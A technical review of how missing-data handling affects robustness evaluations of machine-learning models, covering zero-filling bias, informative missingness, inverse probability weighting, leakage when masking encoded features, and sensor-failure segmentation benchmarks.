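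The ranking could easily change. The settings Gupta describes total 30, and six of them put a gap at the end of the window. In these six, XGBoost's error rose by only 8 to 37 per cent. If the score weights all 30 equally, an average rise of roughly 50 per cent in those six would have erased XGBoost's lead over the LSTM. A rise of that size is quite plausible, because XGBoost's error rose by 145 per cent when half of the values were missing, more than the LSTM's or the transformer's.

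The six settings also give extra weight to one type of failure. Gupta presents "pre-event" gaps and "disruption-proximate" failures as separate scenarios, but both remove the end of the window and differ only in how much they remove. The LSTM does worst on this failure, so it is penalized for it twice.

The study is also small. Gupta trained each model once, so the variation between training runs is unknown, and the 0.001 difference between the transformer and the CNN could be due to chance. The models were trained on only 200 of the 9,270 available shots. Gupta argues that this lowers accuracy but not relative robustness, because relative robustness depends on the architecture. The benchmark does not test that claim, and training on more shots would also expose a model to more natural gaps.

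### Real gaps at MAST

Gupta examined 300 MAST shots to see which failures occur in practice. The interferometer, which measures plasma density, and the D-alpha spectrometer, which measures light from hydrogen, had the most missing data. Each lacked about 15 per cent of its readings on average, nearly always in one block at the start of the shot. Both instruments start recording on the same trigger, so when it fires late, they lose the same stretch of data. The plasma current was never missing in these 300 shots or in the full dataset described in *TokaMark*.

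Gupta's figures probably understate some of the other gaps. The average for soft X-ray cameras is 1.9 per cent, but 15 of the 300 shots had no camera data at all. Those shots alone would bring the average to 5 per cent, so it must leave them out. *TokaMark* gives 17.3 per cent for the full dataset and 23 per cent for the saddle coils, a type of magnetic sensor.

The scenario where the interferometer and spectrometer fail together is therefore realistic, at least in the choice of instruments. The gaps at the start of the window are less realistic because they blank every channel at once, including the plasma current and even the planned current, which is a schedule set before the shot and not a sensor reading.

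The evidence is weakest for sensor failure at the end of the window. Gupta argues that heat and electromagnetic shocks damage sensors just before a disruption, but the gaps in the 300 shots were mostly at the start. A tokamak expert told Gupta that instruments on other machines more often fail after a disruption has begun. Sensors may still fail just before a disruption, at MAST or elsewhere, and this would matter a great deal, but the MAST records do not show how common such failures are or whether the failed sensors would read zero.

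Zero-filling the interferometer and the spectrometer together was the most realistic scenario and one of the least harmful, raising no model's error by more than 20 per cent. Gupta suggests that the models had learned to work without these two instruments because their data were so often missing in training. Gupta describes the training data as clean, but the natural gaps appear to have been left as zeros. The models would then have been trained on zeros from these two instruments but not on zeros in the plasma current, where zero-filling was far more harmful.

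## When the number or pattern of missing values predicts the answer

In the fusion tests, zeros did harm partly because they looked like readings from a machine with no plasma. A large number of zeros can also shift a model's output, whatever each zero means. If gaps in the training data are more common for some answers than for others, a model can also learn to predict the answer from the gaps. Either effect can change a robustness score even when the model uses the remaining inputs equally well.

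### How the number of zeros shifts the output

Yi, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Why Not to Use Zero Imputation?*, describe what they call the variable sparsity problem: under zero-fill, a network's expected output depends on how many of its inputs are missing. Their simplest theorem covers a network without bias terms or nonlinear steps, whose inputs go missing completely at random. Its average output is

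E[output] = (n₀w₁)(n₁w₂) … (n_{L−1}w_L) × μ × p

Here L is the number of layers, n₀ the number of inputs, n₁ the number of values the first layer outputs, w₁ the first layer's mean weight, μ the mean input and p the share of inputs present. The average output is proportional to p.

A layer with 100 inputs, a mean weight of 0.01 and a mean input of 1 has an average output of 100 × 0.01 × 1 = 1.0 when all inputs are present. When half of them are zero-filled, the average drops to 0.5. If the model raises an alarm whenever the output exceeds 0.8, most alarms may stop, even if the other 50 inputs contain all the information needed for a correct prediction.

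The theory is weaker for realistic networks. For common nonlinear functions, Yi and colleagues prove only that a lower bound on the average output depends on p. They also assume the weights are random and independent of the inputs, which fits an untrained network better than a trained one. Their experiments give more direct evidence. In one, they hid random selections of a user's ratings from a film recommender, and its predictions varied with the number of ratings left, although average ratings in the data were similar for users who had rated few films and users who had rated many.

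### Centring the inputs

If the inputs average zero, the formula gives an average output of zero for every p. Standardising the data therefore removes the shift in the mean, but not the change in spread. Suppose the 100 inputs are independent, with a standard deviation of 1, and every weight is 0.01. Each input that is present adds 0.01² to the variance of the output, so the variance is 0.01 when all inputs are present and 0.005 when half are zero-filled. With zero-filling, the output stays closer to zero and crosses a fixed threshold less often.

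Noise-fill can prevent this. A random value with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 adds as much variance as the reading it replaces, which brings the total back to 0.01. The noise doesn't help the model predict anything, but it keeps the output in its usual range.

In a deeper network, the change in spread can become a change in the mean again. Many networks use ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. For normally distributed values with mean zero, the average after ReLU is about 0.4 times the standard deviation. In the example, this average would fall from 0.040 to 0.028 when half of the inputs are zero-filled, so later layers would still receive a signal that depends on the number of missing inputs.

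### Rescaling by the number of observed values

Yi and colleagues propose a correction, sparsity normalization, that multiplies every observed input by K/k, where k is the number of values observed in that example and K is the average of k over the training set. If K is 75, the correction multiplies a complete set of 100 inputs by 0.75 and a set of 50 by 1.5. In the first example, this makes the average output 0.75 in both cases. Ordinary dropout rescales all examples by the same factor.

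The correction fixes the mean, but its effect on the spread depends on how the inputs are related. The table continues the example with centred inputs and gives the standard deviation of the output. K is 100, and the correction doubles the remaining inputs when half are missing.

| Input | Independent inputs | Every pair has a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| Half zero-filled | 0.07 | 0.36 |
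| Half noise-filled | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| Half zero-filled, the rest doubled | 0.14 | 0.71 |

Noise-fill restores the spread of the inputs' sum only when the inputs are independent. Correlated inputs tend to rise and fall together, so their sum varies much more than it does when independent noise replaces some of them. Rescaling makes the spread too large for independent inputs but works well for correlated ones, which are more common in practice.

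Yi and colleagues tested the correction on South Korean health-insurance records of about 300,000 people. The networks predicted five diseases from 34 examinations, with every input scaled from 0 to 1, so a zero represented the lowest possible value. For diabetes, the AUC rose from 0.9121 with plain zero-fill to 0.9283 with the correction. It rose by between 0.005 and 0.016 for the other four diseases. On ten small public datasets, the correction made no clear difference.

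The shift in the mean may not be the main reason for the gain. Mean-fill also removes that shift, because each missing input then contributes its average amount, but its AUC for diabetes was 0.9117, no better than zero-fill's. Rescaling may have helped in another way, such as by making training more stable. The margin of error over five training runs shrank from 0.0097 to 0.0011.

The correction also requires a mask. *An Interdisciplinary and Cross-Task Review on Missing Data Imputation* points out that in counts of gene activity in single cells, a zero can be a real count or a missing value. The number of observed values is then unknown.

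### Predicted risk of death and the number of tests

In the paper's most worrying example, Yi and colleagues trained an LSTM to predict death in hospital from 48 hours of intensive care records with 35 types of measurement. They took one patient's record, hid random selections of the results and compared the predictions. The more results the network received, the higher its predicted risk of death, although death rates in the data did not rise with the number of tests.

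One sick patient's record would be weak evidence, because predicted risk should rise as more bad results become visible, but Yi and colleagues report the same trend for other patients. The simple formula does not explain the trend either, because they had standardised the inputs, so a zero meant an average result. The network's nonlinear steps may have turned the change in spread into a change in predicted risk.

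After rescaling, the predicted risk no longer depended on the number of tests. The AUC was 0.8152 with the correction and 0.8177 without it, a difference well within the margin of error. An evaluator who looked only at the AUC would have missed the problem and seen no benefit from fixing it.

In many hospitals, however, sicker patients do have more tests. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Those with severe, life-threatening disease had lab results on about five times as many days as healthy patients. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* similarly notes that testing becomes more frequent as patients' disease gets more severe and their treatment more complex. A model trained on such records can learn something about how ill a patient is from the number of tests.

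### A gap that predicts the label

In the two-sensor example, positive and negative cases are equally common, and A is right 90 per cent of the time and B 70 per cent. Suppose that A is missing in 40 per cent of positive cases and 10 per cent of negative ones. Among cases without A, the positive share is then 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1), or 80 per cent. On these cases, the rule "missing means positive" is right 80 per cent of the time without using any sensor reading.

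A missing reading from A adds ln(0.4/0.1) = 1.39 to the log-odds of a positive label, while B can subtract at most 0.85. A model that maximises accuracy therefore answers +1 whenever A is missing and ignores B, even though that sensor still works. The gap is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right output but is not the evidence the test is meant to measure.

The table gives accuracy on the cases without A, for three ways of building the test.

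| When A is missing, the model | Natural gaps | A removed from every case | A removed at random from cases that had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers +1 | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Follows B | 70% | 70% | 70% |

If the test data keep their natural gaps, the shortcut makes the model look robust. If the evaluator removes A from every case, the model still answers +1 and its accuracy drops to chance. Accuracy in the last column is even lower because 60 per cent of the cases that had a reading from A are negative. An evaluator who starts from incomplete data and hides more of it at random would get this result.

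Whether 80 or 50 per cent is the correct score depends on why inputs will be missing when the model is used. If the cause is a broken cable, which has nothing to do with the label, testing with the natural gaps inflates the score by 30 points. Random removal deflates it by 30 points if the model will be used where its training data came from, with the same gaps.

The shortcut works only if the model can recognise the filler. If the developers had filled the natural gaps in the training data with random readings of +1 or −1, the model could not have learned to treat a gap as a sign of a positive label, or to switch to B when A was missing. Its overall accuracy on data with the natural gaps would be 80 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for a model that follows B when A is missing and 87.5 per cent for one that uses the shortcut.

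*ITU-DESC* (2026), a dementia risk score based on the UK Biobank health study, uses this kind of noise-fill. Its developers point out that random draws remove any information in which measurements were available. To check whether this affected their conclusions, they retrained the model and let its decision trees handle missing values directly. The same six inputs, including age and genetic risk, remained the most important. This suggests that the ranking doesn't depend much on the filler, but it doesn't show how much the pattern of missing values could have improved accuracy.

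### When a gap is legitimate evidence

Some missing values are legitimate evidence rather than shortcuts. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) argues that the absence of a test may be informative about a patient's condition, because it reflects the patient's needs and the doctors' decisions. A doctor would use the same clue. *Prediction Modeling from an EHR-Derived Allostatic Load Index with Informatively Missing Biomarkers* (2026) suggests treating "missing" as its own category, since filling the gap would force the patient into either the healthy or the unhealthy group.

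Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima (2026), in *Prediction with Missing Data*, separate two things that a model can estimate:

- Pr(Y | observed values), which ignores the fact that some values are missing.
- Pr(Y | observed values, mask), which uses that fact as evidence.

The best prediction that uses the mask is at least as accurate as the best one that doesn't, as long as the reasons values are missing stay the same. If knowing which values are missing adds no information about the outcome beyond the observed values, the two predictions are the same.

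One example comes from 678 accident patients at a hospital in Bordeaux, 147 of whom had severe injuries. The record of whether a patient needed oxygen was missing for 32.7 per cent of the severely injured and 13.7 per cent of the others, so about 40 per cent of patients without the record had severe injuries. Among patients with the record, the share was 18 per cent whether or not they needed oxygen. Whether the record was missing was therefore much more informative about severity than its value.

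The direction of the effect can be hard to guess. In Catoire and colleagues' data, a missing oxygen measurement was a bad sign, even though they suggest that staff may skip the measurement for patients who seem stable.

Their models made little use of this evidence. The team measured the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Predicting the overall rate of 21.7 per cent for every patient would have scored 0.170. Training a separate model for each pattern of gaps was only slightly better, at 0.165. Filling the gaps with plausible values was worse, at 0.228, and adding the mask to that method raised the score to 0.299. Catoire and colleagues attribute the poor result with the mask to a model too simple to let the meaning of a reading vary with the pattern of gaps.

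### When recording practice changes

Using gaps to predict the answer depends on stable recording habits. If the Bordeaux hospital began measuring oxygen routinely, a gap would no longer mean what it meant in training. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) describes this as a separate kind of change in the data, in which doctors alter what they record and when, while the patients stay the same.

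In the two-sensor example, the shortcut is more accurate than sensor B only while more than 70 per cent of the cases without A are positive. If A is missing in 10 per cent of negative cases, it must be missing in more than 23 per cent of positive ones. If the two rates swapped, so that A was missing mostly in negative cases, the shortcut would be right only 20 per cent of the time. Giving the model the mask does not prevent this, because the mask shows which values are missing but not why.

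Even when missing values reveal nothing about the answer, a change in how often they occur can make a model less accurate. Zhou and colleagues consider two inputs that are exact copies of each other. In the training data, the first is almost always missing, so a linear model learns to rely on the second. If the second is almost always missing in use, the model does no better than guessing the average, even though the first input now supplies the same information. If values go missing at random in both training and use, developers can correct a linear model without new labels by comparing how often each input is nonzero in the two datasets.

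Another option is to train models to rely less on inputs that are often missing, as *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values* (2025) does. According to the paper, these models can do worse than models with a mask when the gaps are informative, and they can also degrade if the pattern of gaps changes.

The test should therefore match the intended use. *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods* (2025) used simulations and a real example to study how developers handle missing data when they build, test and deploy clinical models. Many common combinations of methods across these stages gave biased estimates of performance or made performance worse than necessary.

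The arrangement of the gaps can matter even when their number stays the same and they are unrelated to the label. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Missingness-Pattern Mismatch on Method Selection for Time-Series Classification*, removed 5 to 30 per cent of the values from 64 time-series datasets, either at scattered points or in one block. They filled the gaps by linear interpolation, then used validation data to choose the best of three classifiers. Choosing a classifier on validation data whose pattern of gaps differed from the test data's lowered test accuracy, averaged equally over the classes, by 1.14 points overall and by 2.46 points when 30 per cent of the values were missing.

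Most of the loss occurred when missing values were scattered in the test data but came in blocks in the validation data. When the patterns were reversed, the effect was small and not statistically significant. A benchmark with the wrong pattern can therefore lead a developer to choose the wrong model and give that model a misleading score.

### How gaps distort the value of a modality

Using only complete examples removes the need for filler, but it can also bias the result. *ICYM2I* (Choi, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2025), presented at ICLR 2026, shows this while studying how much a modality would add if it were always available, using data that contain it only for some cases. A hospital might use the answer to decide whether to order a scan for everyone, and that decision would change the pattern of missing data.

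Their simplest example has two inputs, X₁ and X₂, that are 0 or 1 with equal chance. The label is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, so neither input alone predicts it. The team then removed X₂ and the label from 20 per cent of cases with X₁ = 0 and 80 per cent of cases with X₁ = 1. Among the complete cases, X₁ is 0 four times out of five, and whenever X₁ is 0 the label equals X₂. A model that receives only X₂ therefore seems to predict well on the complete cases, with an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.49 on the full data.

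The correction, called inverse probability weighting, gives each complete case a weight of one divided by its probability of being complete. Suppose there are 1,000 cases, 500 with each value of X₁:

| | All cases | Complete cases | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ = 0 | 500 | 400 | 1/0.8 = 1.25 | 500 |
| X₁ = 1 | 500 | 100 | 1/0.2 = 5 | 500 |

The weighted cases have the same balance as the full data, and the AUC for X₂ alone returns to 0.49. In further simulations, the estimates came closest to the truth when the team used the weights in both training and testing.

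The correction was less successful on real data with artificial gaps. The team removed 70 per cent of the text from a collection of hateful and harmless memes. A model that used only the images had an AUC of 0.57 on the full data, 0.61 on the complete cases and still 0.61 after correction. The correction did improve a separate measure, the amount of information found only in the images, which was 0.00 on the full data, 0.04 on the complete cases and 0.01 after correction.

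The team also applied the method to 98,397 patients at a New York hospital to test whether chest X-rays help detect structural heart disease when an electrocardiogram (ECG) is available. Only 12.8 per cent of the patients had an X-ray. The share of information about the disease that came from the X-ray alone fell from about 5 per cent without the correction to 1.8 per cent with it, and the team concluded that X-rays are not independently useful for this diagnosis.

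The drop in that percentage is weaker evidence than it seems, because the information found only in the X-ray was 0.01, to two decimal places, both before and after the correction. Its share fell because the estimated total rose from 0.22 to 0.57, mostly through information that the ECG and the X-ray share. That total looks too high. With 20.56 per cent of patients affected, knowing the diagnosis for certain would provide only 0.73 bits, and a model that captured more than three quarters of this should have an AUC well above the reported 0.83. The AUC is simpler support for the team's conclusion, since after the correction it was 0.82 with the ECG alone and 0.83 with both.

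The weights are reliable only if the recorded data explain why cases are incomplete and every kind of case has some chance of being complete. Choi, Jeanselme and colleagues repeated the example with X₁ and X₂, but made the gaps depend on the missing values themselves. This time X₁ alone appeared useful, with an AUC of 0.80 instead of 0.51, and the correction made no difference. An evaluator cannot tell which situation applies from the incomplete data alone, so they have to decide using knowledge of how the gaps arose.

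## Masking encoded features instead of the raw input

In many multimodal models, encoders process the raw input and a smaller network makes its prediction from the encoded features. An evaluator can hide a word by deleting it before the encoder reads the sentence, or by zeroing the word's vector afterwards. The second method takes less compute because the encoder runs only once. It is also common. Miyoshi and colleagues, for example, masked pre-extracted features in their emotion tests. But masking features can remove much less information than one would expect from the missing rate.

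### One sentence masked in two places

In the sentence "The lawyer questioned the judge", the missing rate is 20 per cent whether an evaluator deletes "lawyer" before encoding or zeroes its vector afterwards. If the evaluator deletes the word before encoding, the remaining words do not show whether one person or several did the questioning, because "questioned" has the same form for both. If the evaluator zeroes the vector after encoding, the encoder has already used "lawyer" to compute the other four vectors, which may still show that the subject was a single person.

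Let E be the encoder, x the input, m the mask and f the filler. The two tests then give the prediction network different inputs:

- masking before encoding: E(m·x + (1 − m)·f)
- masking after encoding: m·E(x) + (1 − m)·f

Masking words before encoding leaves the same surviving vectors as masking the encoded vectors only if each vector depends on its own word alone. This is true of GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, but not of BERT, a widely used language encoder that adjusts every word's vector to the sentence around it.

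Klafka and Ettinger (2020), in *Spying on your neighbors*, measured how much information a word's vector contains about the words around it. They generated thousands of five-word sentences like the one above and trained small classifiers to answer a question about one word from the vector of another. With GloVe, the classifiers did no better than chance. With BERT, they could reliably tell from any other word's vector whether the subject was singular or plural, and usually whether it was a living thing. They identified the subject's gender correctly about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

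The classifiers had more trouble picking the exact subject from 30 candidates. They did far better than chance but made many mistakes, so the surviving vectors seem to preserve a missing word's general properties better than its identity. That may be enough for sentiment classification, which requires recognizing that a missing word was negative but not that it was "terrible". But Klafka and Ettinger did not test sentiment.

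Adding more words between the subject and the other words made little difference to BERT, so hiding a few neighbouring vectors as well would not solve the problem. In GPT, by contrast, which reads from left to right, only the subject's own vector and those after it contained information about the subject. If a gap runs to the end of the sentence, the remaining vectors from such an encoder contain no information about the missing words.

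Vision transformers have the same problem, because their patches exchange information. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) distinguishes early masking, which hides parts of the image before the network processes them, from late masking, which hides the resulting features. Its method blocks attention to and from hidden patches in every layer. *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (2026) compared early and late masking on a score designed to reveal leakage between parts of an object. The early-masking score was about three times the late-masking score on photographs of birds and ten times on faces. It concludes that all the networks it tested leak heavily.

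### A sentiment model tested both ways

In October 2026, Kong and colleagues reported how this leak affected a robustness score. Their model combines a core network, which uses text, audio and video, with a version of BERT adapted to sentiment. They tested it on 728 validation clips, each with one, two or all three modalities damaged. Each damaged modality lost 40 per cent of its positions in one continuous span.

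The team ran both the standard test on encoded features and the stricter test described earlier, in which they deleted the matching text before encoding. They then put the resulting vectors back in their original positions and left the audio, video and masks unchanged.

| Measure | Complete input | Masked after encoding | Text deleted before encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined model, macro-F1 | 0.634 | 0.639 | 0.607 |
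| Core network alone, macro-F1 | 0.614 | 0.606 | 0.581 |
| Combined model, average error | 0.565 | 0.572 | 0.593 |

The average error on complete input is a weighted average of the errors that Kong and colleagues give for four groups of clips.

When inputs are missing, the combined model's macro-F1 rises slightly in the standard test but drops by 0.027 in the stricter one. Average error rises by 0.007 in the standard test and by 0.028 in the stricter one, so the standard test detects only about a quarter of the harm. The proportion is similar for the core network's macro-F1.

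These figures probably understate the gap for clips with missing text. Only four of the seven combinations of damaged modalities include text, so the two tests are identical for many clips.

Leakage may not explain the whole gap. Kong and colleagues chose the combined model's settings partly by its score on these same clips with encoded features masked, which favours the standard test. One such setting, an adjustment to the class probabilities, raised that score from 0.630 to 0.639 but lowered the corresponding score on held-out clips from 0.650 to 0.634. Deleting text also leaves BERT with broken sentences such as "The questioned the judge", while the team had trained the rest of the model on vectors from complete sentences, so the stricter score partly reflects how the model handles broken text. It is still the better guide to what happens when a speech recogniser misses those words, because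 the recogniser would produce the same broken text.

Whether words are masked before or after encoding also affects explanations of the model's predictions. For each clip, Kong and colleagues took the word whose masking most reduced the probability of the predicted class, and compared the effects of masking it after encoding and deleting it before encoding. The rank correlation between the two effects, where 1 means the same order, was 0.67 for the predicted strength of sentiment and 0.29 for the class probability. Deleting a word also shifts the later words, which accounts for some of the disagreement.

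How much information leaks depends on how much of the input each vector covers. In a separate system for processing raw clips, Kong and colleagues computed many of the audio features from 25-millisecond windows. Such features can contain traces of sounds just outside a gap, but not of a word spoken two seconds earlier. Masking a long stretch of these features would remove nearly all the sound in that stretch.

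### Seven measurements spread over 256 values

Information can also be spread across the numbers within a single vector. In *Rethinking GNNs and Missing Features*, Ferrini, Lachi and colleagues (2026) tested this on AIR, a dataset of 430 air-quality monitoring stations with seven measurements each. They used graph neural networks, which classify each station from its own data and that of nearby stations.

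The team trained an autoencoder, a network that encodes data so that it can reconstruct the original, to turn each station's seven measurements into 256 values. They then removed values at random, from the raw measurements for one model and from the 256 learned values for another. Removing half of the learned values lowered F1 less than removing a fifth of the raw measurements. With raw measurements, F1 fell from 0.930 on complete data to 0.899 with 10 per cent missing and 0.859 with 20 per cent missing. With learned values, it fell from 0.922 on complete data to 0.905 with 50 per cent missing and 0.896 with 70 per cent missing.

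The cause is redundancy among the encoded values. Suppose each of the 256 values were a different weighted sum of the seven measurements. Any seven of these sums would normally be enough to calculate all the measurements, because seven equations can determine seven unknowns. With 70 per cent of the values missing, about 77 remain, well over the seven needed. The raw measurements from a single station have no such redundancy. With 20 per cent of them missing, only 21 per cent of stations (0.8⁷) still have all seven. A real autoencoder may use more complicated formulas, but it can spread information in the same way.

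The two curves come from different models, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled. But the models score similarly on complete data, so a difference in general ability is unlikely to explain such a large gap. A more basic problem is that the autoencoder received complete measurements. If a station's ozone sensor broke, the autoencoder would receive six measurements and a filler, and all 256 of its outputs could change. No broken sensor would erase half of the outputs and leave the rest intact. Ferrini and colleagues therefore consider learned features unsuitable for testing robustness to missing measurements.

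Text vectors are redundant too. Takeshita and colleagues found in *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact* that removing up to half of the values at random lowered performance by less than 10 per cent across six encoders and 26 tasks. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) found that the effect of compressing text vectors depends on the task. Classification stayed close to its original accuracy, while retrieval, which searches for relevant documents, got worse sooner. For one encoder, classification barely changed down to 256 dimensions, but retrieval had already declined at 1,024.

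Sparse data can make a missing rate misleading even without an encoder. Cora, a standard dataset of scientific papers, describes each paper with 1,433 values that show which words it contains, and 98.7 per cent of them are zero. Zero-filling half of the values changes only about nine per paper, because the rest were zero already. Ferrini and colleagues prove that the information lost per paper is at most

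d × μ × h(s)

where d is the number of values, μ the missing rate and h(s) the uncertainty in a yes-or-no value that is zero with probability s. They argue that sparse data therefore make every model look robust. However, at a missing rate of 50 per cent the limit for Cora is about 70 bits, while a label with seven possible topics contains at most 2.8 bits. The formula would allow all the information about the label to disappear.

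Their experiments are better evidence that such datasets are too easy. On Cora and two similar datasets, F1 stayed high until 85 to 90 per cent of the data were missing. Sparsity alone cannot explain that result, because the test removed all the features of randomly chosen papers. The models must have relied on the remaining features and the links between papers.

### Malformer's two kinds of zero

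When a whole modality is missing, an evaluator can feed zeros to its encoder or replace the encoder's output with zeros. Howard, Aryal and colleagues (2026) found in *Malformer* that the two methods can have very different effects. Malformer detects malicious Windows programs from four inputs: the program's disassembled code, a graph of its function calls, and an image and an audio clip made directly from the file's bytes. Each input has its own encoder, and a final network combines the encoders' outputs. With no inputs deliberately removed, accuracy was 98.3 per cent.

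Zeroing the image encoder's output lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points, but feeding the encoder an all-zero image heavily skewed the predictions, although the paper gives no figure. A zeroed output adds nothing to the next layer's sum, whereas the encoder can turn an all-zero image into a non-zero vector that the final network uses as information about the program.

Howard and colleagues suggest that this happens because of how they made the images. Each image holds three mebibytes, and they padded shorter programs with zeros, so the amount of black indicates a program's size. An all-black image would look like an extremely short program. This may be part of the reason, but an image made entirely of ones also skewed the predictions, and padding never adds ones.

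They also point out that a zeroed output resembles the dropout they used in training, although ordinary dropout does not zero a whole encoder's output. Zeroing an encoder's output sometimes hurt performance, with a drop of 4.1 points for the audio encoder.

The small loss from removing the image also depended on the other inputs. Removing the function-call graph alone lowered the score by 3.3 points, but removing both the graph and the image lowered it by 19.4. The image was therefore useful, and the other inputs could replace it only while the graph was available.

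The image and audio are always available because they require only the file's bytes. The code and graph require disassembly, which is less reliable. On the large dataset, the team could not extract the code for 16 per cent of programs or the graph for 21 per cent. When either is missing, Malformer receives an encoded empty string in both training and testing, so this filler matches a failure that occurs in practice.

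Which inputs are naturally missing is also related to whether a program is malicious. In the same dataset, 96 per cent of programs with a graph but no code were malicious, while 82 per cent of those with code but no graph were harmless. Malformer's accuracy was 99.6 per cent on test programs that lacked only the code and 99.3 per cent on those that lacked only the graph, compared with 97.8 per cent when it had both. The gaps themselves may have helped it classify the programs, so these scores do not show how it would perform if extraction failed for reasons unrelated to whether a program is malicious.

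### Matching the mask to the failure

Each masking method corresponds to a different real failure.

| Method | Matching failure |
|---|---|
| Delete words before encoding | A speech recogniser misses part of a sentence |
| Feed zeros to the encoder | A camera sends black frames and the system does not notice |
| Zero some of the encoded vectors | A device encodes the complete input, but some vectors get lost on the way to the prediction network |
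| Zero an encoder's whole output | The system detects a failed input and switches off its encoder |

Masking encoded features is therefore a fair test for a system that loses vectors after encoding, but too easy a test for a microphone that cuts out mid-sentence. If each modality has its own encoder, the leak affects only partial gaps, because zeroing every text vector removes all the text information. A score averaged over missing rates from 0 to 1 still includes the leak at the rates in between.

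Replacing the masked vectors with noise instead of zeros would not stop the leak. In the formula for masking after encoding, the filler f appears only where m is 0, while the leaked information is in the vectors where m is 1. Those vectors are the same whether f is zero, noise or a learned token. Kong and colleagues used a learned token and still found a gap between the two tests.

Noise-filling leaves the prediction network with access to information about the missing words. The noise may lower the score by disturbing the network, which could make the test look stricter, but the lower score would match the effect of actually losing the words only by coincidence. Adding noise to the surviving vectors would hide some of the leaked information, but it would also damage information the model is supposed to keep. To remove the leak, the evaluator has to mask the input before encoding or stop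 the encoder from using the masked parts in any layer.

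## Benchmarks that treat missing and noisy inputs as separate tests

Zero-filling and noise-filling arguably test different abilities. Zeros simulate absence, where a sensor delivers nothing, while noise simulates corruption, where it delivers something wrong. An engineer who wants to know what happens when someone unplugs a camera learns little from random pixels. On this view, noise is not a stricter and better test just because a model scores well with zeros and badly with noise, and evaluators should report the two abilities separately.

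### Driving scenes with failed sensors

Liao, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Multi-modal Semantic Segmentation under Sensor Failures*, built a benchmark along these lines. In semantic segmentation, a model assigns every pixel of a scene to a class, such as road or pedestrian. The scenes come from DELIVER, a simulated driving dataset with four modalities: an ordinary camera, a depth map, LiDAR and an event camera, which records changes in brightness. The team tested five models, all trained on the four modalities together, under three conditions:

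- **Entirely missing.** Every value of one, two or three modalities becomes zero.
- **Randomly missing.** A random 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the values in the affected modalities become zero.
- **Noisy.** All four modalities receive salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels fully dark or fully bright, and all except the event camera also receive Gaussian noise. The lightest level combines a standard deviation of 0.1 with a 5 per cent density of salt and pepper, and the heaviest combines 0.5 with 20 per cent.

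The noisy condition is additive noise, not noise-fill.

The table gives the mean intersection over union across 25 classes, in per cent. The intersection over union for a class is the number of pixels labelled as that class in both the model's output and the correct answer, divided by the number labelled as that class in either.

| Model | Complete | Entirely missing | 75% zeros | 50% zeros | 25% zeros | Light noise | Medium noise | Heavy noise |
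|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 66.1 | 45.0 | 45.3 | 48.2 | 51.6 | 24.0 | 13.3 | 4.0 |
| MAGIC++ | 67.3 | 44.9 | 47.1 | 49.3 | 53.9 | 33.1 | 18.3 | 8.7 |
| StitchFusion | 68.2 | 42.0 | 45.2 | 48.3 | 53.1 | 24.9 | 17.1 | 9.3 |
| CMNeXt | 66.3 | 37.9 | 42.2 | 47.5 | 53.6 | 35.2 | 16.4 | 2.3 |
| GeminiFusion | 66.9 | 37.1 | 39.8 | 42.4 | 49.7 | 5.5 | 4.1 | 3.3 |

The models do not keep their order. MAGIC is first when whole modalities are missing and fourth under light noise. CMNeXt goes from fourth to first, and then to last under heavy noise. The rank correlation between the entirely missing and light noise columns is only 0.1, which supports the case for separate tests. (The paper's text names MAGIC++ as the best model with whole modalities missing, but its own table puts MAGIC ahead by 0.12 points.)

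However, the models' order also changes between the zero tests. With 25 per cent zeros, CMNeXt is second and MAGIC fourth, and the order is nearly the same as under light noise. The orders with 50 per cent zeros and medium noise also differ by only one swap. With five models this could be chance, but scattered zeros seem to have more in common with noise than with the loss of a whole sensor. This may be because half of salt-and-pepper noise consists of scattered dark pixels.

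The sizes of the drops are weak evidence about whether noise is worse than absence, because the noise affects all four modalities at once, while the missing-input tests always leave at least one intact. The missing-input averages cover 15 combinations, including the complete input. Three more are effectively complete because they lack only LiDAR, the event camera, or both, and zeroing both changes no model's score by more than 0.02 points.

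The models' ranking under heavy noise means little. GeminiFusion scores zero on 23 of the 25 classes, so its overall score of 3.3 comes entirely from sky and vegetation. It ranks above CMNeXt only because it still recognises most of the sky.

Liao and colleagues also compute an expected score, assuming that each sensor fails independently with probability p. A combination with k failed sensors out of four then has the weight

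pᵏ(1 − p)⁴⁻ᵏ

At p = 0.2, complete input has a weight of 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent, and MAGIC++ leads StitchFusion by 59.2 to 58.0. At p = 0.05, the weight of complete input rises to 81 per cent and StitchFusion leads by 65.8 to 65.5, mostly because it is the best model on complete input. The better choice of model therefore depends on how often inputs are expected to fail, even when zeros are the only filler.

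### A quarter of the depth map

The detailed results raise a harder problem for separating absence from corruption. The table shows how many points each model loses when zeros replace the camera image, the depth map or a quarter of the depth map, with the other modalities intact.

| Model | Whole camera image | Whole depth map | Quarter of depth map |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 7.7 | 23.3 | 22.1 |
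| MAGIC++ | 9.0 | 26.2 | 20.2 |
| StitchFusion | 12.5 | 34.5 | 20.8 |
| CMNeXt | 15.4 | 43.4 | 18.6 |
| GeminiFusion | 12.1 | 50.7 | 22.5 |

CMNeXt loses 15.4 points when the camera fails, more than the other models, and Liao and colleagues conclude that it relies too much on the camera. However, it loses almost three times as much when the depth map fails.

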